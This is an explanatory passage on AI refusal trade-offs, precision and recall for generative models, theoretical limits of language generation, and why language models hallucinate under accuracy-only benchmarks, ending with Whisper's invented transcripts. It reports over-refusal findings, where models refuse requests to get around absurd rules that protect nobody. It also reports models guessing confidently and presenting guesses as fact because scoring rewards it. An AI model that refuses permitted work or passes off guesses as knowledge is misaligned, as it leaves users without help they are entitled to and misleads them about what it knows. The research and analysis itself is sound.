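The case for caution is that a missed attack can do far more harm than a wrongful refusal. If helping with an attack is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, a model should refuse any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of leading to an attack. Such harm is plausible, since the UK AI Security Institute judges in Anthropic's card for Opus 5 that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them.

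But if one in 1,000 requests to look for bugs came from an attacker, and nothing in the text distinguished that request from the others, the same rule would refuse all 1,000. The other 999 might include people trying to fix their own software, and attackers could still exploit the bugs they didn't find. The harm attributed to a miss should also include only what a refusal would have prevented, which is small if the attacker could easily get the same help elsewhere.

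Critics also point to refusals that protect nobody. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) tested 18 model configurations with requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that allowed justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4% of the time, even when the request raised no separate safety concern. In 57.5% of cases they discussed the reasons against the rule but still declined to help. A model gets only the user's account and can't easily check whether a rule is unjust. That is a reasonable argument for caution when the rule protects other people, but a much weaker one when the rule is absurd and protects no one.

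No single level of caution suits both bioweapons and silly rules, because the harm from a miss differs so much between them. It also helps to know who is asking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released with two levels of safeguards, the stricter one for general use. For Opus 5, Anthropic lifts some cyber blocks for security workers who join a verification programme. This lets the company keep a cautious default while wrongly refusing fewer professionals, but students and hobbyists who can't get verified still face the stricter filter. They do benefit from Anthropic's decision to allow searches for bugs in source code, which applies to everyone.

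## Accuracy against variety in generated samples

A chatbot can withhold good answers by refusing harmless requests, and a generative model can also lose good output by producing the same few things repeatedly. An image generator trained on photographs of faces might produce flawless portraits that all look alike, or a wide range of people with misshapen ears. Researchers measure these two failures with versions of precision and recall for generative models. Precision is the share of a model's output that resembles real data, and recall is the share of real data that the model could produce. Both describe a whole collection of samples, whereas precision and recall for a long answer describe its individual claims.

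The most common score for image generators, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), combines failures of accuracy and variety in one number. In *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) compared two generators of celebrity faces with FIDs of 65 and 62. One produced reasonable faces but too many dark images, and the other produced more varied images with more visible flaws.

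### Comparing two distributions

Suppose that 50% of a set of real pet photographs show cats, 30% dogs and 20% rabbits. A model trained on them produces 80% cats, 10% dogs, no rabbits and 10% shapeless blurs. The simplest way to measure precision and recall considers only whether each kind of image occurs at all. Cats and dogs make up 90% of the model's output, so precision is 90%, and they make up 80% of the real photographs, so recall is 80%. But this method counts dogs as fully covered, although the model produces only a third as many as it should.

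Sajjadi and colleagues take frequencies into account. They split the real distribution *P* and the model's distribution *Q* into a shared part, μ, and a remainder:

P = βμ + (1 − β)ν_P

Q = αμ + (1 − α)ν_Q

Here ν_P is real data that the model misses and ν_Q is noise that the model adds, so α is precision and β is recall. The split isn't unique, because the surplus cats could count as noise or as a sign that other animals are missing. A number λ determines how to count them:

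α = sum of min(λP, Q) over all kinds of image

β = α / λ

A kind of image can be up to λ times as common in the output as in the real data before the excess counts as noise. The pet model gives these values:

| λ | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 90% | 56% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 1/3 | 27% | 80% |

At λ = 1.6, all the cats count as realistic because 80% is 1.6 times 50%. At λ = 1, 30 percentage points of cats count as noise, and precision drops to 60%.

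Plotting these pairs gives a curve that looks like a classifier's precision-recall curve. Sajjadi and colleagues stress that it describes a single model, so moving along it doesn't change what the model produces. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (2019) shows how the curve relates to thresholds. If a detector flags an image as generated when that kind of image is more than λ times as common in the model's output as in real data, the model's precision equals λ times the share of real images that the detector wrongly flags, plus the share of generated images that it misses. At λ = 1, the detector flags cats and blurs. It wrongly flags half the real photographs and misses the 10% of generated images that show dogs, so precision is again 60%.

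Because real images don't come sorted into kinds, Sajjadi and colleagues used a trained network to describe each image with a list of numbers, grouped images with similar numbers into 20 clusters, and compared how many real and generated images each cluster contained.

### The nearest-neighbour method

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, found that this method gave low precision to a face generator whose images were excellent but very similar. They suspect that the near-identical images formed clusters with no real images in them. Their own method goes back to the simpler question of whether an image lies in the region that the other collection occupies:

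1. Take equal numbers of real and generated images, usually 50,000 of each, and use a trained network to turn each image into a list of numbers.
2. Draw a sphere around each real image that just reaches its third-nearest real neighbour.
3. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these spheres.
4. Draw spheres around the generated images in the same way. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one of them.

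For example, suppose the network turns each image into a single number and each sphere reaches only the nearest neighbour. The real images are at 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. Each is 10 away from its nearest neighbour, so the real ranges together cover 0 to 70. The generated images are at 28, 32, 48, 52, 90 and 94. Four of the six lie between 0 and 70, so precision is 67%. Each generated image is 4 away from its nearest neighbour, so the generated ranges cover 24 to 36, 44 to 56 and 86 to 98. Only the real images at 30 and 50 fall inside them, so recall is 33%.

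Kynkäänniemi and colleagues applied the method to StyleGAN, a generator of faces. Two versions had similar FID scores, though nearly every image from one was broken and the other produced high-quality but less varied images. The method's precision measure clearly distinguished the two.

### Settings that act like a threshold

StyleGAN turns a list of random numbers into a face, and extreme numbers tend to give unusual faces, which are more often malformed. Truncation pulls the numbers toward their average or excludes the extreme ones. With full truncation, every face is the same, so precision is high and recall is zero. As Kynkäänniemi and colleagues loosened the truncation, precision fell and recall rose. Moving extreme values to the edge of the permitted region preserved more variety for a given precision than discarding them. Training the model without a layer meant to encourage variation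 raised precision and lowered recall.

Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, have a setting called the guidance scale. At each step the model makes one prediction with the user's prompt and one without it, then multiplies the difference between them by this scale. A higher scale produces images that match the prompt more closely but vary less.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Temperature, *T*, changes these probabilities before the software picks one:

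new probability = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose a model has four possible answers to a question, each a single token, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The table shows how often it gives a false answer in two cases.

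| Setting | Probabilities of the four answers | False output if the last two are false | False output if only the first is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 38%, 29%, 21%, 12% | 33% | 38% |
| Temperature 1 | 50%, 30%, 15%, 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 68%, 25%, 6%, 1% | 7% | 68% |
| Temperature near 0 | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 53%, 32%, 16%, 0% | 16% | 53% |
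| Top-p of 0.8 | 62.5%, 37.5%, 0%, 0% | 0% | 62.5% |

If the last two answers are false, lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts false output from 20% to about 7%. It also makes the valid output less varied, as the first answer's share of it rises from 62.5% to about 74%. If the most likely answer is a popular misconception, the same change raises false output from 50% to 68%. Lowering the temperature reduces errors only to the extent that the model's more likely answers are also more often true. It also can't make the model abstain. At a temperature near 0, the model still gives its most likely answer, however unlikely that answer is to be right.

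Raising the temperature can also reduce variety. At a temperature of 2, the two valid answers are closer to equally likely, but the second appears slightly less often than before (29% instead of 30%) because the false answers take up more of the output.

### Precision and recall of language models

Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, applied the nearest-neighbour method to text. They had models such as Llama-2 and Mistral continue the first ten words of web articles, collected 4,000 texts from each, and used an older model, GPT-2, to turn the texts into lists of numbers. Models further trained to follow instructions had higher precision and lower recall than the versions without that training. MAUVE, an earlier measure that combines quality and variety in one score, showed no clear difference between the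 two groups. Larger models had higher recall.

Adding examples to the prompt restored some of the lost variety. When Le Bronnec and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models for Wikipedia-style biographies, recall was much higher with several examples, though the gain levelled off. Comparisons between model families are less reliable because their sampling settings differed. The Llama-2 models, for instance, ran at temperature 0.6 and the Pythia models at 1.0.

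Precision in this sense doesn't measure truth. A biography with an invented birthplace can read like a real one and fall well inside the region of real text. Le Bronnec and colleagues found that precision rose with quality ratings, but those ratings came from GPT-3.5, which scored how coherent, interesting and Wikipedia-like each text was.

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, then studied how temperature affects both measures. At most points in a text, only a few tokens are acceptable. For programming problems, the researchers estimated that about 0.03% of a strong model's vocabulary accounted for 90% of the probability of the next token. The model still gives every other token some probability, and a higher temperature increases their combined probability. Even a small increase matters because the risk applies to every token. If each token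 has a 1% chance of being unacceptable, a 100-token text has a 37% chance of containing only acceptable ones. At 2%, that chance falls to 13%.

The experiments mostly agreed with this analysis. Lowering the temperature reduced recall on every task and raised precision in all but one setup. For programming and story-writing, raising the temperature improved recall little or not at all, and raising it further reduced recall.

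For the programming results, Verine and colleagues measured precision as the chance that one attempt solves a problem, and recall as the extra chance of solving it when the model gets 100 attempts. This recall can fall even when the model can solve just as many problems as before. If the success rate for one attempt rises from 20% to 30% and the rate for 100 attempts stays at 60%, recall falls from 40% to 30%.

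Since adjusting the temperature did little to raise recall, they changed the training instead, giving more weight to text to which the model assigned low probability. One version of this raised a small model's recall on stories from 8.9% to 12.6% and left precision almost unchanged, moving it from 81.4% to 81.3%. On simple mathematical programming tasks, the same kind of training raised recall from 36.6% to 48.1% but cut precision from 42.0% to 6.4%. Training was also sometimes less stable.

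### Weaknesses of the measures

One unusual image can badly distort the results of the nearest-neighbour method. If the earlier example had another real image at 130, that image's range would run from 60 to 200, because its nearest neighbour is 70 away. The generated images at 90 and 94 would then count as realistic, and precision would rise from 67% to 100%.

A model can even get perfect scores by copying. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) considers a model that reproduces only the two training images farthest apart, which in the example are those at 10 and 60. Each image's range reaches the other and covers everything between them, so precision and recall are both 100%.

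In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020), Naeem and colleagues proposed replacing precision with density and recall with coverage. Density is the average number of real images' spheres that each generated image falls in, divided by the number of neighbours each sphere reaches. Coverage is the share of real images whose sphere contains at least one generated image. In the example, adding the outlier at 130 raises density by a quarter, from 1.33 to 1.67, while precision rises by half. The model that copies two images has a recall of 100% but a coverage of 67%, and with thousands of real images its coverage would be close to zero.

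Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested these and four other pairs of measures on simple artificial data, for which they could work out how a good measure should behave. They judged each measure against 30 pass-or-fail criteria. Density passed 18 and coverage 13, compared with 11 for Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' precision and 9 for their recall. Density passed more than any other measure of realism, and no measure of variety passed more than coverage. But in some tests with many dimensions, density rose to about 200, although two identical distributions give a density of about 1. Every measure failed to react properly when the real and generated data differed completely in one dimension and matched in many others.

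Räisä and colleagues conclude that all current measures are flawed and that none can show whether a model is good in absolute terms. They answer the objection that real data look nothing like their tests by arguing that a measure that fails in many simple cases is unlikely to work in complex ones. They accept that an imperfect measure can be useful if its users know where it fails. A comparison of one model at two truncation settings, using the same real images and network, therefore deserves more trust than a claim that the model covers 40% of real faces.

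Researchers still disagree about what to use instead. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) argues for full curves, because two numbers leave out the differences between the extremes. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) keeps density and coverage but limits the size of the spheres. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) measures how far generated texts lie from real ones and how the frequencies differ. On five collections of Wikipedia text, it gave similar results to the nearest-neighbour method.

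### Generation in the limit

These experiments can't show whether better training could remove the conflict between accuracy and variety. Some learning theorists study whether it could be removed with unlimited data. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, imagine an adversary who chooses a "language", meaning a set of valid strings, from a possibly infinite list of candidates. The learner knows the list but not which language was chosen. The adversary reveals valid strings one at a time, and every valid string eventually appears. The learner succeeds if, after some finite point, it produces only valid strings that the adversary hasn't yet revealed. This is possible only if the language is infinite.

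Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can succeed for any countable list of candidates (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). This was surprising because Gold and Angluin had shown that for most such lists, no learner can reliably work out which language the adversary chose. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains that the learner doesn't need to identify the language. It forms a chain of candidates that fit the strings so far, each contained in the one before, and picks a string from a candidate far down the chain. Eventually that candidate is the true language or part of it, so the string is valid, but the learner may leave much of the language out.

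A small example shows why this trade-off is hard to avoid. Suppose the valid strings are either all the integers or all the integers from some lowest value upward. A learner that always adds one to the largest number so far will never make a mistake, but it covers almost nothing. Now suppose a learner is claimed to reach full coverage without errors, whichever language an adversary chooses. The adversary can list numbers from 0 upward until the learner's possible outputs are exactly the remaining numbers from 0 upward. The adversary then reveals −1, waits for the learner to adjust, reveals −2, and so on. The infinite sequence includes every integer, so the language has no lowest value. Yet the learner keeps returning to a range that has one, and never settles on full coverage.

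Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved a general version for strings drawn at random from the language. They call a learner consistent if the chance that it can produce an invalid or already seen string falls to zero as the data grow. They say it has breadth if the chance that it can produce every unseen valid string rises to one. If no learner can identify the language from a given list of candidates, no learner in a broad class can have both properties. The class includes any program that writes one token at a time using finite computation for each, including today's language models. The result still holds if the learner may miss a finite number of valid strings, at least if its set of possible outputs eventually stops changing.

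Kalavasis and colleagues show that consistency and breadth become possible together for any countable list if the learner also receives invalid strings labelled as such. They suggest that feedback after the main training, in which people or programs mark answers as wrong, could reduce hallucinations without making output repetitive. The theorem doesn't show how much feedback this would take.

The proof also doesn't show how often a deployed model must be wrong. It gives no error rate, unlike Kalai and Vempala's statistical lower bound on hallucination. A model fails consistency if it gives even one invalid string a probability of one in a trillion, and it fails breadth if it misses a single valid string. By that standard, a language model that gives every token some probability is inconsistent, even if users never see an error. Real models also have length limits, so they can produce only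 finitely many strings. Nobody has shown that the facts people ask about behave like the hard lists in the proof.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) moves closer to practice by allowing the learner a fixed error rate. For every combination of error rate and breadth, it finds a list of languages that a learner can handle at those levels but not at stricter ones. Researchers don't yet know when a higher error rate allows more breadth, or what effect limited computing power has, which most of this theory ignores.

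## Why language models guess when they do not know

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another gave the name of an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to two stages of a model's development. Learning to predict text makes a model produce some false statements even if all its training text is true. Later, developers compare models using tests on which guessing scores better than answering "I don't know".

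### Turning a generator into a classifier

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. The resulting base model assigns a probability to every statement it could produce. Choosing a probability threshold turns the model into a classifier that labels statements above the threshold valid and the rest invalid. Kalai and colleagues prove that if this classifier makes many mistakes, a well-trained base model must also produce many false statements.

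They assume that every statement in the training text is true, which favours the model. Half of the classifier's test items are true statements, which appear as often as they do in the kind of text the model learned from. The other half are plausible false statements, picked at random. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of plausible false statements. The bound is:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

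- err is the share of the model's output that is false.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the classifier labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| / |E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones.
- δ is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

Suppose the statements give the birthdays of 100 people, and real text mentions each person equally often. With 365 possible dates per person, there are 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones, so the threshold is 1/36,400. The model has learned 80 birthdays and gives each of those 80 true statements the correct probability of 1%. For each of the other 20 people, it spreads the 1% evenly over all 365 dates, so each date gets a probability of 1/36,500, just below the threshold.

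The classifier therefore accepts the 80 birthdays the model has learned and rejects everything else. It wrongly rejects 20% of the true statements, which make up half the test, so its error rate is 10%. The share of output above the threshold is 80% for both the model and real text, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 10% − 0.3%, or 19.7%. The model's actual rate of false output is 19.9%, because it names a date at random for one person in five and these guesses are nearly always wrong.

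The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. A false statement above the threshold makes up more than 1/|E| of the model's output but only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so such statements add at least twice as much to the false output as to the classifier's error rate. Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are true statements that it rejects, which make up 20% of real text in the example. If δ is zero, 20% of the model's output also falls below the threshold. Almost all of this output must be false, because there are only |V| true statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

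Pretraining tends to make δ small because it rewards a model for giving high probability to its training text. If a model's output contained too few statements from above the threshold, its fit to that text would improve if the probabilities of those statements were all raised by the same factor and all probabilities were then rescaled to sum to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the rate at which the fit would improve, so a model with a large δ could still be improved easily. A small δ doesn't require much knowledge, though, because a model that gave every statement the same probability would have a δ of zero.

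A similar bound covers models that respond to questions. It replaces |V| / |E| with the largest number of valid responses to any question, divided by the smallest number of false ones. For birthdays this ratio is 2/364, or about 0.5%, because both the correct date and "I don't know" count as valid.

### Facts that appear only once

The classifier's error rate is hard to measure for a real model, but for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, researchers can estimate it from the singleton rate. This is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. The singleton rate is 20%, so Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

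The model may have memorised those 200 birthdays, so it will not necessarily get them wrong. The singleton rate matters because it estimates how often the next question will be about someone new, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If someone removes one statement at random from the collection, there is a 20% chance that its subject appeared only once and is therefore missing from the rest. New statements from the same source should therefore be about an unfamiliar person roughly 20% of the time.

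For an unfamiliar person, nothing in the training data favours one date over another. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* uses this in its proof by imagining that chance picks the missing birthdays only after training has finished. No training method could then do better than one correct guess in 365. The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

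err ≥ singleton rate − 2 / (smallest number of false answers) − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − δ

Here *N* is the number of training examples and ln is the natural logarithm. With a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million, so 20% is a good approximation only for very large collections. For those, the minimum can't be much higher than 20%, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a method with an error rate of at most about 20.1% on 100 million examples. The method memorises every answer it has seen, abstains as often as the training text does, and otherwise picks a date at random.

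The 20% figure also depends on users asking about people as often as the training text mentions them. A user who asks only about celebrities should see fewer errors, and one researching obscure ancestors should see far more. According to Kalai and colleagues, an empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely confirms the link between singletons and hallucinations.

Other errors have different causes. Models often invent academic references, although most publications appear in several places online and so should have a low singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues suspect that this happens because neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. A model can also be badly suited to a task. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. It reads the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes counting letters difficult.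 A related model, DeepSeek-R1, reliably counts letters by spelling the word out first. Real training text also contains falsehoods, which a model may repeat.

### Systems that the bound does not cover

The bound applies to models with a small δ, but a model with a large δ can avoid false statements. Suppose the model in the birthday example says "I don't know" about the 20 people whose birthdays it hasn't learned. It then makes no false statements, and all its output lies above the threshold, compared with 80% of real text. This raises δ to 20% and lowers the bound to zero.

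Kalai and colleagues describe a system that looks up answers in a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it would be terrible at predicting ordinary text. They call a model calibrated when δ is small, which is different from having accurate confidence in an answer. The model that declines to give 20 people's birthdays may still correctly assign each possible date a probability of 1 in 365.

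Some researchers think no system can avoid hallucinating. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) offers several proofs. One numbers all possible models and questions, then defines the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. Another uses the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop. Turing proved that no algorithm can solve this for all programs, so a model that always answers yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

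Kalai and colleagues reject the general claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. This objection applies to both of the proofs by Mohsin and colleagues. The halting-problem proof covers only models that must answer yes or no, and the other counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Mohsin and colleagues mention refusing to answer but count it as a failure because it leaves the model incomplete. Their proofs show that no model can answer every question correctly, which Kalai and colleagues accept, but not that a model must present its guesses as facts.

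### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train the base model further in a stage called post-training, which often reduces hallucinations and could teach the model to abstain whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to teach this, because most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for both a wrong answer and an abstention.

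If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns zero, guessing never scores worse than abstaining. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better whenever *p* is above zero. If the correct answer is on a finite list of candidates, at least one candidate has a probability above zero, because the probabilities on the list add up to 1. On 3,650 questions about unknown birthdays, a model that guesses will score about ten points more than one that abstains, but it will also make about 3,640 false statements.

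The proof assumes that abstaining is never the correct response, but a few tests are designed to include questions where it is. For example, one question in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing a bombing. The model has to say who probably planted the bomb, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

Few of the tests that developers advertise give credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave none. On SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software, admitting failure scores the same as submitting a broken fix. The exception, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a partly invented answer can still score higher than "I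 don't know".

Kalai and colleagues argue that improving accuracy won't eliminate the problem, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find, so accuracy will never reach 100%. Web search helps, but if a search finds nothing, the scoring still favours a guess. They also argue that a model doesn't have to be large to identify questions it can't answer. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one with a little knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

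They think adding a separate hallucination test wouldn't solve the problem either, because a model that abstains more would still lose points on all the other tests. They want to change how the main tests are scored instead.

### The penalty for a wrong answer

To make abstaining worthwhile, a test can subtract points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −*L*. An answer with a probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L* on average. This is above zero when

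p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence target, *t*, the probability of being right above which answering pays. A test designer who wants a particular target can turn the formula around:

L = t / (1 − t)

This is the cost formula from the message filter, with a false alarm costing *L* and a miss costing 1.

A wrong answer loses 1 point at a confidence target of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives the same formula but mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, which would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds. The version in *Nature* has the correct penalty of 3.

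A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving *t* points for an abstention and zero for a wrong answer. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because it is easier to understand.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and several national exams use them. Kalai and colleagues make the new proposal of stating the penalty in each question, which they call an open rubric. When the penalty isn't stated, a model can't determine whether a test rewards best guesses or only reliable answers, so a model that abstains often will do better on some tests and one that usually guesses will do better on others. Stating the penalty could let one model do best on all of them by adjusting how often it abstains.

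### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

Applying these penalties to OpenAI's SimpleQA results (24% right and 75% wrong for o4-mini, 22% and 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini) gives the following scores per 100 questions:

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Abstaining every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −201 | −56 | 0 |
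| 0.9 | 9 | −651 | −212 | 0 |

The newer model scores higher than o4-mini once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04 points, equivalent to a confidence target of 4%, so it is the better choice for anyone who minds false answers even slightly. But at a target of 50%, which suits a user who needs answers to be more likely right than wrong, it scores below zero on these questions because only 46% of the answers it gave were correct. A program that always said "I don't know" would score zero, so it would be better for that user.

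These scores are a little unfair to both models because their prompts didn't mention a penalty. Kalai and colleagues ran both models again on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first without instructions about scoring and then with an instruction to always give a best guess.

| Model and instructions | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no scoring instructions | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
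| GPT-5-mini, no scoring instructions | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, asked for a best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, asked for a best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

The new percentages differ from OpenAI's earlier ones, but the pattern is similar. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy in the ordinary test came from leaving more questions unanswered.

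Instructing GPT-5-mini to guess made it answer about another 62% of the questions. Correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and wrong answers by 55.9. It was therefore right on only about 9% of the extra questions, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer without the instruction. Abstaining on the extra questions was the better choice for any confidence target above about 9%.

### Telling a model what an error costs

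Kalai and colleagues examined whether accuracy tests discourage efforts to reduce hallucinations by trying a simple remedy on four larger models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained. The table shows the average score per question without and with this check.

| Model | No penalty, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
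|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

On the ordinary accuracy test in the first column, the check lowered every model's score, by as much as 13 percentage points for Grok 4. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. With a penalty of 1, the check raised every score, even when the question didn't mention the penalty. Stating the penalty also helped without the check, raising Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22.

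The gains in the third column are weaker evidence for the proposal. The models there were instructed never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a procedure in which the model picked the better of its two answers. Those gains come from answering the question a second time, and a developer could seek the same benefit on an ordinary accuracy test without making the model more cautious.

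Stating the penalty didn't make the models cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of a model's answers were correct, although under the instructions answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being correct was above 75%. The models were therefore overconfident as well as willing to guess.

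Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users rarely state a confidence target. A model could learn to abstain only when a question mentions a penalty, and guess otherwise. Tests without a stated penalty are closer to ordinary use, but their designers must decide how bad each error would be for the user. An invented weight limit for a lift could kill someone, while an invented acronym usually does little harm.

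### Other reasons for guessing

The experiments show that accuracy scores penalise caution, but they don't show how much of the guessing in current models results from this. OpenAI released a model that abstained on 52% of SimpleQA questions even though this lowered its accuracy, so developers don't always put accuracy scores first. The experiment with Qwen3-8B, in which a reward for admitting uncertainty led to far more abstentions, is better evidence that incentives matter, but it changed the reward used in training rather than public benchmarks.

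People who rate answers during post-training may prefer confident ones, particularly if they can't easily check them. Mohsin and colleagues list overconfidence from human feedback among the causes of hallucination, though they attribute it to grading that treats uncertainty as an error. Raters who miss mistakes would also weaken any penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and declining to answer scores 0. A model then gains on average by answering whenever its confidence is above 50%. If raters mistake 30% of wrong answers for correct ones, that threshold falls to about 29%. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders also sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. However, their preprint cites evidence that training on human feedback has reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common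 misconceptions.

Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards, may also damage its confidence estimates. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. Rewarding accuracy could cause this. Suppose a model gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B 40%. If it picks A 60% of the time and B 40%, it will be right 52% of the time, but if it always picks A, that rises to 60%. Training therefore pushes the probability of choosing A towards 100%, and the original 60% can no longer be seen in the model's choices. A model that has lost this information can't reliably follow a confidence target, even if the test includes one.

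Unfamiliar facts in post-training are a cause of guessing that depends less on benchmark scoring. In a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, fine-tuning a model on new information first lowered its hallucination rate and later raised it. One possible explanation is that examples whose answers the model has no basis for knowing teach it to respond confidently anyway. Changing how benchmarks are scored wouldn't remove those examples from the training data. Kalai and colleagues cite the finding in their preprint but don't say how much of the problem it explains.

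Users may also dislike abstentions, which would give companies a reason to prefer models that guess even if every benchmark penalised errors. The SimpleQA experiments don't measure whether users dislike them. A low confidence target may suit users who can check an answer in seconds, and a tentative guess at an acronym could be more useful to them than no answer. It would help if the model said it was guessing, but tests that count only correct answers, errors and abstentions have no separate score for "I'm not sure, but it may be the Production Guild of Great Britain".

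## Making a model answer only when it is confident enough

A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining score better than guessing, but abstaining at the right times also requires a confidence score that is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, discards text using a score and an explicit threshold, yet it still outputs sentences that nobody spoke.

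### Whisper and silence

Whisper writes a transcript one token at a time and also estimates the probability that the audio contains no speech. By default, its software discards the transcript if that probability is above 0.6. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short interview recordings through the default version in 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper added invented text to 187 of the transcripts, or 1.4%. One transcript included a line about a "blood-soaked stroller" after a sentence about calling the fire department to rescue a man and a cat. Whisper invented text more often for people who paused for longer.

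Later tests used audio with no speech at all. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, found that a newer version, large-v3, wrote text for 44% of a set of everyday sounds and 76% of a set of city noises with the default threshold on. They also varied the threshold on the medium-sized model:

| Discard text if the no-speech probability exceeds | Non-speech clips with invented text | Speech clips discarded |
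|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 42.8% | 0.09% |
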